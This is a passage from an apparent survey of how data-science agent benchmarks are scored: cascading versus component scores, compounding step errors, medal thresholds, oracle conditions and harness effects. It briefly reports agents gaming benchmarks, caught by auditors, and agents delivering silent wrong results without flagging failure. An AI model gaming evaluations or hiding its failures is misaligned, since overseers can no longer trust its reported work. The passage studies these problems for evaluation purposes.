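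Seeing the logs and code helps a grader find unsound methods. Luo and colleagues' automated auditor detected methodological faults with 51% accuracy from the finished paper alone, and with 74% when it also had the logs and code. In *Automating ML for Science*, auditors from three model families all caught the gaming in five runs where people had already found it. But the researchers had based the auditing instructions on the kinds of gaming in those runs, so the test does not show how well the auditors would detect other kinds.

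Model auditors and automated checks can miss subtle faults. In a study of scientific code, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), model auditors missed 7 of 81 faulty programs in all sixteen readings under one condition, and 19 under another. Some of these programs may have been correct, because the tests that labelled them faulty contain errors. *AdaPRA* (2026) describes a process grader that treats the agent's own validation score as unverified and runs its own checks. One check looks for a single column that predicts the outcome almost perfectly. This check would find the payment date in the earlier example, but it could easily miss a leak as small as those in LeakBench.

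Benchmark designers can avoid part of the dispute by making the outcome test more like real use. For prediction tasks, they can remove from the test rows anything that would not be known when the prediction is made. *ArrivalBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to data pipelines by testing whether a pipeline that was correct at first remains correct as later data arrive. For example, code that counts a corrected order as a new one would pass a test on the first day's data but fail once corrections came in. Such tests penalise unsound methods through their results and leave the agent free to choose any sound method.

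This approach does not work for DMAIC-Bench's stop decisions, where the important difference is in what the report says about a number. Three language models read the experts' 60 cases and classified 30%, 52% and 72% of stop decisions as having invalid conclusions, compared with the experts' unweighted 45%. All three models agreed on 34 of the 60 cases, and their verdicts on those cases matched the experts' 88% of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest accepting the unanimous verdicts and sending the rest to experts, which would roughly halve the human reading but leave about one in eight of the accepted verdicts wrong.

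## How pass marks and chains of steps shape the total score

Even if every part of an agent's work gets the right grade, a benchmark's designers still have to combine the grades into one score. They decide how good a part must be to pass, and how many parts must pass for the task to count. These decisions can halve the score, or reduce it almost to zero, without any change in the agent's work.

### One pipeline under several scoring rules

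In DAComp's implementation tasks, an agent builds a data pipeline from a detailed specification. An average pipeline has about 37 tables in three layers: 16 staging tables hold the cleaned raw data, 12 core tables combine that data, and 9 final tables hold the figures the business uses.

Lei and colleagues score this work in more than one way. For the component score, they run each table's code on correct inputs and give credit for every table that comes out right. For the cascading score, they give a table no credit if any table it depends on is wrong.

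| Model | Component score | Cascading score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 30.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 55.3 | 27.7 |
| o3 | 35.6 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.2 | 2.4 |

About half of GPT-5's credit for individual tables came from tables that depended on a faulty one. The scoring rule also changes how far apart the models seem. GPT-5's component score is three times Qwen3-235B's, but its cascading score is almost thirteen times Qwen3-235B's.

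A third measure, the strict success rate, counts a pipeline as a success only if every part is correct. Lei and colleagues report it for tasks in which the agent modifies an existing pipeline. GPT-5 had a cascading score of 38.8 on those tasks but produced a fully correct pipeline in only 20% of them, even with eight attempts at each.

Lei and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble organising a whole pipeline, beyond any trouble with writing the code. The drop from 62.0 to 30.8 is weak evidence for this, because ordinary coding errors would cause a similar drop. Suppose every table has a 62% chance of being right given correct inputs, errors are independent, and each core or final table draws on two tables in the layer below. A core table then earns credit only if it and its two inputs are right, and a final table only if it and the six tables below it are right. The expected cascading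 score would be about 36, not far above the actual 30.8.

### The compounding formula

The same reasoning gives a general formula for all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has k steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent, a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that the first two steps are both right is then p × p, and every further step multiplies the result by p again:

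P(task passes) = pᵏ

An agent that gets 95% of steps right has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing a ten-step task if every step must be correct. If each correct step earns credit, the same agent scores 95%. If a step earns credit only when it and all earlier steps are correct, the agent's cascading score is the average of 0.95, 0.95² and so on up to 0.95¹⁰, which is about 76%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the task length H at which an agent's success rate falls to a chosen level s:

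H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 14-step task about half the time. At 99% accuracy per step, the task can be about 69 steps long before the success rate falls to half. The same improvement would raise the score on a benchmark of ten-step tasks from about 60% to 90%. A reader who sees only the total scores could mistake this for a sudden new ability, when the agent has gone from five errors per hundred steps to one. That is still a large gain for anyone who needs long tasks done without a mistake.

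The formula assumes that steps are independent, that accuracy stays constant, and that the agent never repairs an error. Agents often repair errors that cause a crash, as the DABstep agent did when its merchant lookup failed. ELT-Bench has enough data to test the independence assumption.

### Columns and tables in ELT-Bench

In ELT-Bench, a table passes only if every column matches. In the uncorrected rerun that *ELT-Bench-Verified* audited, 46 of 203 tables (22.66%) passed, although 1,572 of the 2,232 columns compared (70.4%) matched. Those columns came from 182 tables, about 12 per table. The other 21 tables never reached a column-by-column comparison.

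If mismatches were independent, a table with 12.3 columns would pass with probability 0.704^12.3, or about 1.3%. Two or three of the 182 tables would then have passed, but 46 (25%) did. When the 21 tables without a comparison are included, 63% of all columns matched, so the pass rate under independence would be about 0.3%, but it was 22.66%.

Differences in table size could explain part of the gap, because tables with fewer columns are much easier to get fully right. If half the tables had 4 columns and half had 20, and errors were independent, the pass rate would be 12%. That is half the actual rate, so the errors probably cluster in certain tables.

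An agent that joins two source tables wrongly can lose valid rows, which may spoil many columns at once. Wrong joins caused nearly a quarter of the mismatches, and in four tasks a single fault affected every column of a table. Failed tables averaged nearly five mismatches each.

At 70.4% accuracy, four independent columns would all match about 25% of the time. A typical ELT-Bench table was therefore about as hard to complete as four independent columns, although it had twelve. The compounding formula gives the right direction for the effect, but applying it to all twelve columns greatly underestimates how often the agent completes a table.

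The unit of scoring can also change which agent wins. On the corrected benchmark, SWE-Agent and the ReAct agent had these results:

| Measure | SWE-Agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Columns matched | 1,854 | 1,986 |
| Tables passed | 66 | 66 |
| Tasks with every table right | 18 | 15 |

ReAct scores higher than SWE-Agent on columns, the two tie on tables, and SWE-Agent scores higher on whole tasks. ReAct leads on columns because more of its tables reached the comparison. Of the columns that were compared, SWE-Agent matched 84% and ReAct 83%. SWE-Agent's slightly higher match rate is uncertain, because another count in the paper implies that SWE-Agent matched only 1,728 columns.

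### When one early mistake counts many times

LongDS seems to avoid all-or-nothing scoring, because each answer in a session gets its own mark. Its 68 tasks contain 2,225 requests, or turns. Xu and colleagues calculate the share of correct answers in each task and average over the tasks. They tested five models available in May 2026. Gemini-3.1-Pro did best with 48.45%, followed by GPT-5.4 (43.50%), Claude-4.6-Sonnet (41.56%), Kimi-K2.6 (39.72%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (31.97%). Each figure has a margin of about seven points either way, so the order of the top four is uncertain.

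Accuracy fell by nearly 47 points between the first tenth and the last tenth of a session. To find out why, Xu and colleagues had a coding agent classify 3,207 wrong answers from 33 of the tasks. The share it attributed to long-horizon errors ranged from 52% for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. These errors include forgetting earlier information and using the wrong version of the analysis, but the largest group was cascade errors, where the current step is right but uses an earlier result that is wrong. People who labelled 200 of the answers without seeing the agent's labels agreed with it 81.5% of the time.

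Suppose an agent defines a group of customers wrongly at request 5 of a 33-request session and makes no other mistake. If 20 later requests use that group, 21 answers are wrong and the agent scores 36%. If it had been given correct inputs for every request, it would have scored 97%. Marking each turn separately works much like DAComp's cascading score here, because the agent has to build on its own earlier results.

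Such inheritance may not explain the whole 47-point fall, since later requests may also be harder. Across the five models, accuracy was 44% on requests that set up something new and 22% on those that returned to an earlier version of the analysis. Agents also took about four fewer steps per request late in a session, so they may have checked less.

Restarting the agent from a correct state would help separate these explanations. At request 20, for example, the evaluators could supply the correct tables, definitions and answers from the first 19 requests. If accuracy then returned to its early level, most of the late failures would have been caused by earlier errors. If accuracy stayed low, either the later requests would be harder or the agent would be losing track of a long session even when the earlier work was correct.

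Xu and colleagues did not try this, but they ran a related experiment with GPT-5.4. Once during each session, they cleared all the variables and intermediate results from the code environment. The agent kept the conversation, including its own wrong answers, and had to rebuild its work from that. Clearing the environment helped slightly on tasks where the agent had been doing poorly or moderately well, and hurt considerably on tasks where it had been doing well.

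Xu and colleagues suggest that the reset removes corrupted results in weak sessions and useful ones in strong sessions. Chance could produce some of the same pattern, because they grouped the tasks by their scores in the uninterrupted run, and tasks with unusually low or high scores in one run tend to have more typical scores in the next. A second uninterrupted run of the same tasks would show how much of the change came from the reset.

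Sinha and colleagues came closer to restarting models from a correct state, although with a much simpler task. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

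They then replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so the length of the session itself lowered accuracy. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so this further fall was not inheritance in the LongDS sense. Seeing earlier mistakes made the models more likely to make new ones. Newer models that reason at length before they answer did not show this effect, so it may not explain much of the fall on LongDS.

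Their way of counting would also work for data analysis. A grader could run the reference code on the agent's own earlier tables and check whether the new step was right given those inputs. The agent with the wrong customer group would then lose one mark instead of 21.

### Valid files, medians and medals

A pass mark can hide as much information as a chain of steps can. Predictions vary in quality by degree, but a benchmark that counts medals records only whether each prediction earned one.

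DSGym's hard prediction tasks come from Kaggle contests, and Nie and colleagues report three pass marks for them: making a valid submission, beating the median entry on the contest's leaderboard, and winning a medal. A submission is valid if the file exists and has the right number of rows and column names. GPT-5.1 on its highest reasoning setting made valid submissions in 85.7% of contests, beat the median in 14.3% and won medals in 4.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.4%, 4.8% and zero on the same marks. Most of the other models also had valid rates above 60% and medal rates close to zero. The benchmark lists 54 contests, but the percentages fit a total of 42, so GPT-5.1's 4.8% probably represents two medals.

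The medal rate leaves out differences like the one between two submissions GPT-5.1 made on its medium setting. One contest asked for the position and angle of every car in a set of street photographs. After finding that an image library was missing and failing some simple checks, the agent submitted the same 11 cars for every photograph, using median values from the training data. This beat 4.57% of entries. Another contest asked for forecasts of traffic to about 145,000 Wikipedia pages. The agent compared several simple forecasting rules on past data, chose the median of the last 30 days because it had the lowest error, and beat 51.33% of entries.

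Both submissions were valid and neither won a medal, so only the comparison with the median distinguishes them. An agent that improved from the level of the car submission to that of the Wikipedia forecast in every contest would gain no medals.

The bar for a medal also moves with the size of the contest. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, adopted Kaggle's own rule for their 75 contests, and DSGym follows it. These are the requirements for a bronze medal, the lowest of the three:

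| Teams in the contest | Rank needed for bronze |
|---|---|
| Up to 249 | Top 40% |
| 250–999 | Top 100 |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% |

An agent that finishes exactly at the top 15% mark would win a medal for coming 30th of 200 teams or 75th of 500, but not for coming 120th of 800 or 300th of 2,000. The thresholds vary with contest size so that a medal represents a similar achievement in each contest, but an agent's medal rate still depends partly on which contests the benchmark's designers chose.

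Chan and colleagues chose the share of attempts that win any medal as their main result because they wanted a demanding target. Only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle contests. In 2024, their best agent, OpenAI's o1-preview in a harness called AIDE, made valid submissions in 82.8% of attempts, beat the median in 29.4% and won medals in 16.9%, including gold in 9.4%. Any of these rates could have been the main result. By October 2025, the system in *The FM Agent* (2025) won medals in 43.56% of contests, including gold in 22.67%. The human scores it competed against were fixed years earlier, and agents can often use newer methods than the original entrants had.

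The choice of pass mark can reverse a ranking too. On a set of 22 easier MLE-bench contests, Nie and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder made a valid submission every time but won two medals, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 19 valid submissions and won five medals.

### Partial credit or all-or-nothing

All-or-nothing scoring often reflects a pipeline's usefulness to its users better than partial credit does. If 11 of a table's 12 columns are right and nobody knows which one is wrong, a person has to check all 12 before relying on any of them. DAComp's component score also assumes correct inputs at every stage, which a company would not have if the agent had built the earlier stages itself.

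Partial credit can also be too easy to earn. For ELT-Bench's "most influential user" column, a grader that gave credit for each correct row would give almost full marks to an agent that filled in only zeros. Giving credit only for whole columns avoids this, so the size of the graded unit matters as much as the decision to give partial credit.

Researchers who want to improve an agent need the finer scores. Under an all-or-nothing rule, two agents that pass no tables both score zero, even if one matches 10% of the columns and the other 90%. An agent could improve from 10% to 90% without changing its score, which might then rise quickly once the first complete table passed. A breakdown by part also shows where to look for faults, such as in the joins or the staging layer.

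Strict scoring also magnifies the effect of faults in the benchmark. The 30 columns that the ELT-Bench auditors deleted were only 1.2% of all columns, but they came from 24 of the 100 tasks. If a task passed only when every column was right, an agent that read the instructions sensibly would have had almost no chance of passing those tasks.

Benchmark designers can report both the strict success rate and the component score from the same runs, as Lei and colleagues do, with little extra work if the grader already checks the parts. Which score is more useful depends on how people will use the agent. A company should look at the strict success rate if it lets an agent rebuild its tables overnight and nobody checks them before the morning's reports. If an engineer corrects each table before the agent starts the next, the component score is closer to what the company will get.

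## What a low score means when the agent works entirely alone

An agent that works alone can score zero without making any mistake in its analysis. It may open the wrong file, read a vague request differently from the grader, fail to start a program, or run out of steps. A low total score does not show which of these happened. Someone choosing an agent needs to know, because a weak analyst and a capable one that needs some help can have the same score.

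### How much help the agent gets

Testini and colleagues treat autonomy as a range, from an assistant that a person directs to an agent with full autonomy. Agents in between consult a person after each step, or only at the end.

Two benchmarks test agents between these extremes, with a language model playing the user. *ConDABench* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives agents vague questions and a user who clarifies them on request. *IDA-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the user lead the agent through an analysis one instruction at a time.

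| Degree of autonomy | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Chooses each step and checks the result | DS-1000 |
| Guided work | Gives one instruction at a time and answers questions | IDA-Bench |
| Work with clarification | Sets the task and answers questions | ConDABench |
| Full autonomy | Sets the task | KramaBench, DSAgentBench |

Few tests cover the middle of the range, although a lot of real work falls there. Only three of the 19 agent benchmarks in Testini and colleagues' 2025 survey included a simulated user.

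An agent working alone has to do work that a person would otherwise do, at least in part. It has to find its own sources, which in KramaBench's astronomy tasks means searching more than 1,500 files. It also has to resolve any ambiguity in the request. Lai and colleagues attribute 24% of failures on KramaBench to agents that assumed a user would clarify something. An agent that ends its run with a question gets no credit on the benchmark, even if the question is sensible.

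An agent working alone also has to operate the software and decide when to stop. In the DSAgentBench runs that Rahman and colleagues inspected for errors, GPT-4o kept going until it reached the 15-action limit 94% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 62% of the time.

### What a simulated user changes

Dutta and colleagues took 1,420 questions from published analyses of public datasets. Their main example is about the correlation between the budgets and ratings of low-budget horror films. The stored answer is −0.1259, but the question does not define "low-budget". The reference program counts films that cost less than $1,000,000, and other thresholds give other correlations. An agent working alone could choose $5,000,000, do everything else properly and still be marked wrong.

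In ConDABench, the agent can ask what "low-budget" means, and a simulated user looks up the threshold in the reference program and replies. The simulated user cannot see the stored answer, provides only the information the agent asks for, and accepts a final answer even if it is wrong. The agent therefore still has to notice that the question is vague.

The threshold in the reference program may be a guess. The source articles rarely include code, so a language model wrote each reference program and revised it until the output matched the published answer. More than one threshold might produce the published correlation. Human experts checked 275 of the tasks and found that about 93% of those needed no correction.

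OpenAI's o3 did best overall. On the 103 hardest tasks, for which the model writing the reference program had needed at least three attempts, o3 answered 56 correctly (54.37%). Some models reached similar overall accuracy with much longer conversations, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had long conversations and scored lower. Dutta and colleagues conclude that newer models solve more problems with less interaction, but are not necessarily better at long collaboration.

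That comparison involves different models, so it does not show how much asking helps any one of them. Evaluators could measure this by running the same model three times: with nobody to ask, with a user who answers on request, and with the threshold already in the prompt. The difference between the first and third scores would show how much the ambiguity lowers the score, and the difference between the second and third would show how much of that loss remains because the agent did not ask.

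IDA-Bench gives the agent more help, but scores are still not high. Its 25 tasks come from recent Kaggle notebooks. During each session, a simulated user gives the agent the notebook's main decisions, about eight per task. The agent succeeds if its predictions are at least as accurate as the notebook's. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tied for first place, each succeeding on 40% of the tasks.

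An agent that receives guidance also has to follow the user's instructions. Claude often went ahead without waiting for instructions and missed information that the user would have supplied. Gemini asked for confirmation before each step and sometimes stretched routine data cleaning over 30 rounds. Claude averaged about 5 exchanges with the user and Gemini about 18, yet their success rates were the same.

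The o3 model came first on ConDABench but last on IDA-Bench, which used different tasks and a different harness. On IDA-Bench, it produced a valid submission in only 12% of runs and succeeded in 4%, or one task in 25. It wrote an average of 1.08 pieces of code per run, so most of its runs barely tested its ability to analyse data. Its low score is therefore poor evidence that it is a weak analyst.

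### From a low score to a missing skill

Anyone who concludes from a low score that an agent lacks analytical skill is relying on five premises:

1. The failed work really was unacceptable, and the grader did not reject sound answers.
2. The task contained everything the agent needed to know, or the agent could have worked it out.
3. The agent found the right data.
4. The agent could operate the software and had enough steps to finish.
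5. Nothing else, such as chance variation between runs, explains the failures.

Audits of ELT-Bench and BIRD have shown that the first premise can be false for a large share of failures. The next three are especially doubtful when the agent works entirely alone, and they cannot be tested from the score alone because every kind of failure lowers it in the same way. Testing them requires an oracle condition, a rerun where the evaluators supply one component, such as the right files, and leave everything else unchanged.

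Suppose an agent finds the right files on a share a of the tasks, and correctly analyses a share b of the tasks once it has them. If the two are independent, its scores are

S(alone) = a × b

S(files supplied) = b

so dividing the first score by the second gives a. An agent that finds the files 50% of the time and analyses them correctly 90% of the time scores 45% alone. So does an agent with those two abilities reversed. When the evaluators supply the files, the first agent rises to 90% and the second only to 50%.

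When an agent has more than one weakness, the gain from giving it the files can understate how often it fails to find them. An agent that finds the files 50% of the time and analyses them correctly 20% of the time scores 10% alone and 20% with the files. The gain is only ten points, even though the agent failed to find the files in half of the tasks, because most of those analyses would have been wrong anyway. The ratio of the two scores shows the problem better than the difference does.

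Evaluators have to change one component at a time. If they supplied the files and clarified the question together, they could not tell from a higher score which change had helped. After testing each change separately, they can test both together to find tasks that the agent fails unless both changes are made.

### Failures in operating the computer

DSAgentBench gives agents a desktop where they must enter even a few lines of Python through a simulated mouse and keyboard. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks of any agent, 56.70%, followed by GPT-5 with 29.81%. All the agents built on open models scored below 1%. Three people, two applied scientists and a master's graduate, completed 85.09% under the same conditions.

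Rahman and colleagues inspected 604 runs by closed models and 150 by open ones and classified the causes of failure. The table shows some of the results. "Screen" means the agent misjudged what was on the desktop or could not control it.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Failures: screen | Failures: terminal | Failures: code | Failures: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B (open) | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
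| GPT-4o | 25% | 80% | 6% | 13% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 42% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 39% | 23% | 28% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 33% | 9% | 44% | 14% |

UI-TARS-1.5-7B and another open model, GUI-OWL-7B, failed because of problems using the on-screen interface in 97–98% of cases. Open models often could not open or control the terminal. UI-TARS had no failures from faulty code, presumably because its runs broke down before the code could matter. Its score of zero is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can analyse data.

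Two results come close to a controlled test. GPT-4o completed 19.34% of the tasks using screenshots alone. When GPT-4o planned the work and a separate open model, Jedi-7B, located items on the screen, the agent completed 0.73%. GPT-4o's knowledge of statistics was the same in both, so the difference must come mainly from how the agents controlled the computer.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether the limit of 15 actions was holding agents back. Raising it to 50 increased GPT-4o's success rate only from 24.54% to 25.81%, or about three more tasks. They conclude that the limit is not the main obstacle. That seems right for GPT-4o, because extra actions don't help much when an agent keeps misreading the screen.

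The 15-action limit may matter more for a stronger agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 12 actions in its successful runs, so a slightly longer task could exceed the limit. This test was run only with GPT-4o.

In another test, GPT-4o was told to use the terminal whenever it would be more direct and reliable. Its success rate rose from 19.34% to 20.73%, or about four more tasks. The agent still had to open the terminal window, type through the simulated keyboard and read the output from a screenshot, so this test doesn't show how it would do without the desktop. A test of that would keep the same tasks and graders but let the agent send code straight to Python and receive the output as text, as DSGym does.

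In some runs, Rahman and colleagues gave the agent both a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text description of the buttons, menus and other items on the screen, with their positions. The tree raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 50.55% to 56.70% and GPT-5's from 23.63% to 29.81%. It hardly helped Claude Sonnet 4, and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent did slightly worse with it. The tree makes buttons easier to find, but the agent still has to work through the desktop, so these gains probably understate what direct access to code would bring.

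### The jump from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 9.21% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.70%. A sixfold improvement in analytical skill between two successive versions would be surprising. Sonnet 4.5 had also done much better on tasks that did not require a desktop. For example, it loaded all the source data in 96% of ELT-Bench's tasks. On DSAgentBench it scored well below GPT-4o, an older model.

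If the shares in the table apply to all 275 tasks, failures in operating the screen or terminal fell from about 57% of tasks with Sonnet 4.5 to 18% with Sonnet 4.6, and failures in code or reasoning fell from 34% to 25%. By this estimate, about four fifths of the improvement came from better use of the computer.

The split is rough because an early failure can hide a later one. If Sonnet 4.5 lost control of the screen before running its code, we wouldn't know whether the code was right. Sonnet 4.6 must have reached the coding stage more often, and it still had fewer failures there, so its coding probably improved too. Part of the improvement could also come from Sonnet 4.6 being better suited to the benchmark's screen size or command format.

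Sonnet 4.6's low score is partly evidence of analytical weakness. Even if every screen and terminal failure had been a success, the model would have completed about 75% of the tasks, ten percentage points fewer than people did. More than half of its failures came from code or reasoning. It also did poorly on a test that doesn't involve a desktop. Xu and colleagues measured its score at 41.56% on LongDS, which runs in a notebook.

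DSAgentBench's published results stop at Sonnet 4.6. Scores rose 47 points between two versions, so the 56.70% score is a poor guide to what newer models can do.

### Whether finding the files is the obstacle

Agents in KramaBench don't have to operate a desktop, but they do have to find the relevant files. Lai and colleagues ran agents in three conditions. In the full condition, the agent searches the whole collection. In the oracle condition, it receives only the files it needs. In the trimmed condition, made for commercial products that accept at most ten uploads, it receives the files it needs along with some irrelevant ones.

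The best agent scored 55.83% in the full condition. Giving agents the right files added 0 to 7 points to their scores, and the best score rose to about 62%. Nine data-science practitioners who had to find the files themselves averaged 76.75%.

Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in seven harnesses. One was their own, RADAR, which records what the agent has seen in the data and checks each proposed operation against that record. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", for example, RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and shows the agent the values that exist. The last column of the table estimates how often each agent fails to find the files, using the formula above.

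| Harness | Agent finds the files | Right files supplied | Estimated failure to find files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Guru | 0.158 | 0.183 | 14% |
| Data Interpreter | 0.301 | 0.382 | 21% |
| AutoGen | 0.372 | 0.522 | 29% |
| DA-Agent | 0.467 | 0.511 | 9% |
| DS-STAR | 0.484 | 0.580 | 17% |
| smolagents Deep Research | 0.532 | 0.545 | 2% |
| RADAR | 0.723 | 0.747 | 3% |

Having the right files raised RADAR's score by only 2.4 points, less than a tenth of its shortfall from a perfect score. Among the other harnesses, Smolagents Deep Research scored highest (0.532) when agents had to find the files, and DS-STAR scored highest (0.580) when they did not. Having the files raised Smolagents' score by 1.3 points and DS-STAR's by 9.6.

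DS-Guru and RADAR gained almost the same number of points, but the gain was a much larger share of DS-Guru's score. Finding files was therefore a weakness for some of these agents, though none came close to a perfect score even when they didn't have to find files. All seven used the same model, so the range of scores from 0.158 to 0.723 also shows that a low score can reflect the harness more than the model.

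Chance could account for the smaller gains. RADAR's gain equals about two and a half tasks out of 104. When Lai and colleagues ran agents three times, the standard deviation was 3.4 points for the best agent and 8.8 for the same harness with o3. In Yan and colleagues' results, smolagents scored 13 points lower on the environmental tasks when it was given only the relevant files, although removing irrelevant files should not make a question harder.

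The result may also not apply to larger collections. Outside astronomy, KramaBench's collections contain between 5 and 136 files. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026), which studies the choice of tables as a separate task, reports that its system chose tables almost perfectly in small, clean databases, with an average F1 of 95.8%. It similarly argues that such tests don't measure how hard it is to find data on a large scale.

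KramaBench gives only mixed support for that explanation. Averaged over the seven harnesses, supplying the files added 11 points in astronomy and 6 points overall. But it added 18 points in the biomedical tasks, which have only seven files to search. There are just nine biomedical tasks, so the difference may be due to chance. The right files may also contain clues to what the question means, in which case the gain comes from help with interpretation as well as with searching.

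### Testing individual steps

Lai and colleagues also broke the 104 tasks into 633 smaller questions, such as which column contains the temperature. The best system answered only 22.05% of these correctly. In a separate check of whole pipeline designs, the best system included 41.71% of the steps that any correct solution needs.

The best score of 55.83% on complete tasks is hard to reconcile with these results, which seem to show that agents lack basic skills. An agent that got each of six necessary steps right only 22% of the time would almost never finish a whole task. The figures may come from different agents. The small questions may also be harder to answer without the context of the full problem, or may require an intermediate result that a successful agent can do without. A test of one step is good evidence about that step only if the step takes much the same form in the full task.

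In newer results, RADAR with GPT-5.6 Luna had no help finding the files and scored 0.738, about three points below the practitioners. With the older GPT-4.1 mini, it scored 0.460. The practitioners' scores varied widely by subject, from 58% in archaeology to 100% in the biomedical tasks. Since the practitioners failed almost a quarter of the benchmark, some of an agent's shortfall from 100% may come from tasks that a competent analyst would also fail, or from faults in the tasks themselves.

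Lai and colleagues took more care than many benchmark designers to avoid such faults. For each task, a second contributor independently attempted a solution, and a third compared that attempt with the original solution and resolved ambiguities in the task's wording.

### Wrong answers that look normal

If missing files do not explain most failures, the failed runs may show what does. *DS-STAR* (2025) describes an agent, also called DS-STAR, that analyses the files first and then repeatedly checks its plan against the results of running its code. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs in which this agent scored zero on KramaBench, DA-Code or DABStep. Despite these checks, 405 of the runs (69.8%) ended in a silent error.

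In one of these runs, the agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the tables without specifying how to match their rows, so the code paired every row of one with every row of the other and produced a neat table of 25 rows. In another case, a join dropped a year of data without an error message.

These data-handling mistakes occurred without any desktop to operate, so they support the view that DS-STAR's low scores partly reflect weak analysis. But Yan and colleagues describe no check of the reference answers. They sorted the silent errors into five categories of agent mistake, such as choosing the wrong data or doing the wrong calculation. If a reference answer was wrong, an agent's correct answer could have been counted among the 405.

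This could matter a lot for DABStep. DS-STAR answered 32.9% of DABStep's 450 questions correctly, so about 300 of the 580 failed runs came from that benchmark. Auto Benchmark Audit had flagged major issues in more than a quarter of the same questions. If a fifth of the 405 silent errors were caused by faults in the benchmark, silent errors would fall from 70% to 56% of failures but would still be the most common kind.

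Like the audit of ELT-Bench, this one covered only failures, so it would have missed any faulty analysis that happened to produce the stored answer. It also examined DS-STAR with only one model. DS-STAR's developers reported 45.24% on the hard DABStep questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about twice the 22.8% that Yan and colleagues measured with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

With the same model, RADAR reduced silent errors across the three benchmarks from 405 to 289. For the two rankings, it rejected the join and required an explicit way to pair the rows, and the agent then matched them by rank. The model could do the step correctly once RADAR had flagged the problem. RADAR did not have the answer, so a company could use the same checks in practice.

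With the checks, faulty transformations, such as bad joins, fell from 12.4% of delivered results to 3.7%, while wrong choices of data or scope fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A program can detect that joining two five-row tables has produced 25 rows, but it cannot easily determine which customers or years a question is about. Avoiding errors of this second kind requires understanding the request, and some may come from ambiguous wording.

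### The case for counting only unaided success

Many users would say that the cause of a failure doesn't matter, because the manager who asked for the answer gets a wrong one whether the agent misused a statistical test or opened the wrong file.

Finding data, working out what a client means and using the available software are a large part of a data scientist's job. An analyst who could do statistics only after a colleague had done all of this would not be very useful. The demands are also reasonable, since people faced the same conditions on DSAgentBench and KramaBench and did better than most agents.

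Oracle conditions, which supply the agent with correct inputs, can also be used to excuse a low score. An agent that receives the right files, definitions and method should pass almost any task, but by then other people have done most of the thinking. The parts of a task may not be separable either. Choosing between two files often requires understanding the question, the variables and the planned analysis, so a failure to find the right file can be an analytical failure.

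This argument is right for someone who plans to delegate the whole job. The unaided score is the relevant one, and it shouldn't be raised because some failures involved using a mouse. But this holds only if the agent will work under similar conditions. A company that can let an agent run code directly has little reason to make it use a desktop, and the agent's results there could be very different from those on DSAgentBench.

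The unaided score is also a poor guide for someone who plans to work alongside the agent. If an analyst will choose the files, the score with the right files supplied is closer to what the two of them will achieve. The different kinds of result support different conclusions:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low score when working alone | Do not delegate similar tasks to this agent in this setup | Why it fails, and how it would do with help |
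| Much higher score with one component supplied | A person or program should supply that component | Whether the agent is strong at everything else |
| Little change with one component supplied | Supplying that component alone will not solve the problem | Whether another weakness is hiding its effect |
| Low score with clear wording, the right files, direct access to code and enough steps | The agent is weak at the analysis itself, if the grading is sound | How much it would improve with another harness |

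Neither DSAgentBench nor KramaBench reports results for the last of these conditions. DSAgentBench kept the desktop, and KramaBench's oracle condition supplies the files but leaves the agent to deal with any ambiguity alone.

Testini and colleagues recommend measuring how an agent's reliability changes with its autonomy and how much human work it still needs. They cite Liu and colleagues' 2023 evaluation of general-purpose agents, in which commercial models needed a median of 2.4 human corrections per task and open models needed between 5 and 8. A similar count for data analysis would help a manager decide whether an agent saves more time than it takes to supervise.

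Even users who delegate everything need to know more than the success rate, because an agent that reports its failures is much safer than one that does not. Suppose two agents each get 70 of 100 tasks right. One reports that it could not complete 25 of the other 30, so it delivers 75 results, and 93% of them are correct. The other delivers all 100, and someone has to check every result to find the 30 that are wrong. Yan and colleagues counted silent errors in 28% of the results delivered by RADAR, the best agent in their study, so even its results would need that kind of checking.

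## How much of a score comes from the harness, the grader and chance

The same model got very different scores in the seven harnesses tested on KramaBench. A statement such as "this model scores 60%" is therefore incomplete without the harness, the grader and the date, since a change in any of these can change the score. Scores also vary by chance, because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice.

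### One model in several harnesses

*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how the harness affects scores on a benchmark of 410 tasks, which was also the official test for the KDD Cup 2026 data-agent competition. Each task gives the agent a question and a folder of about 20 files, and the agent must return a complete table. In one example, the rule for an alert on investment funds is in a video, the figures for comparison are in a long PDF, and the daily prices are in a database.

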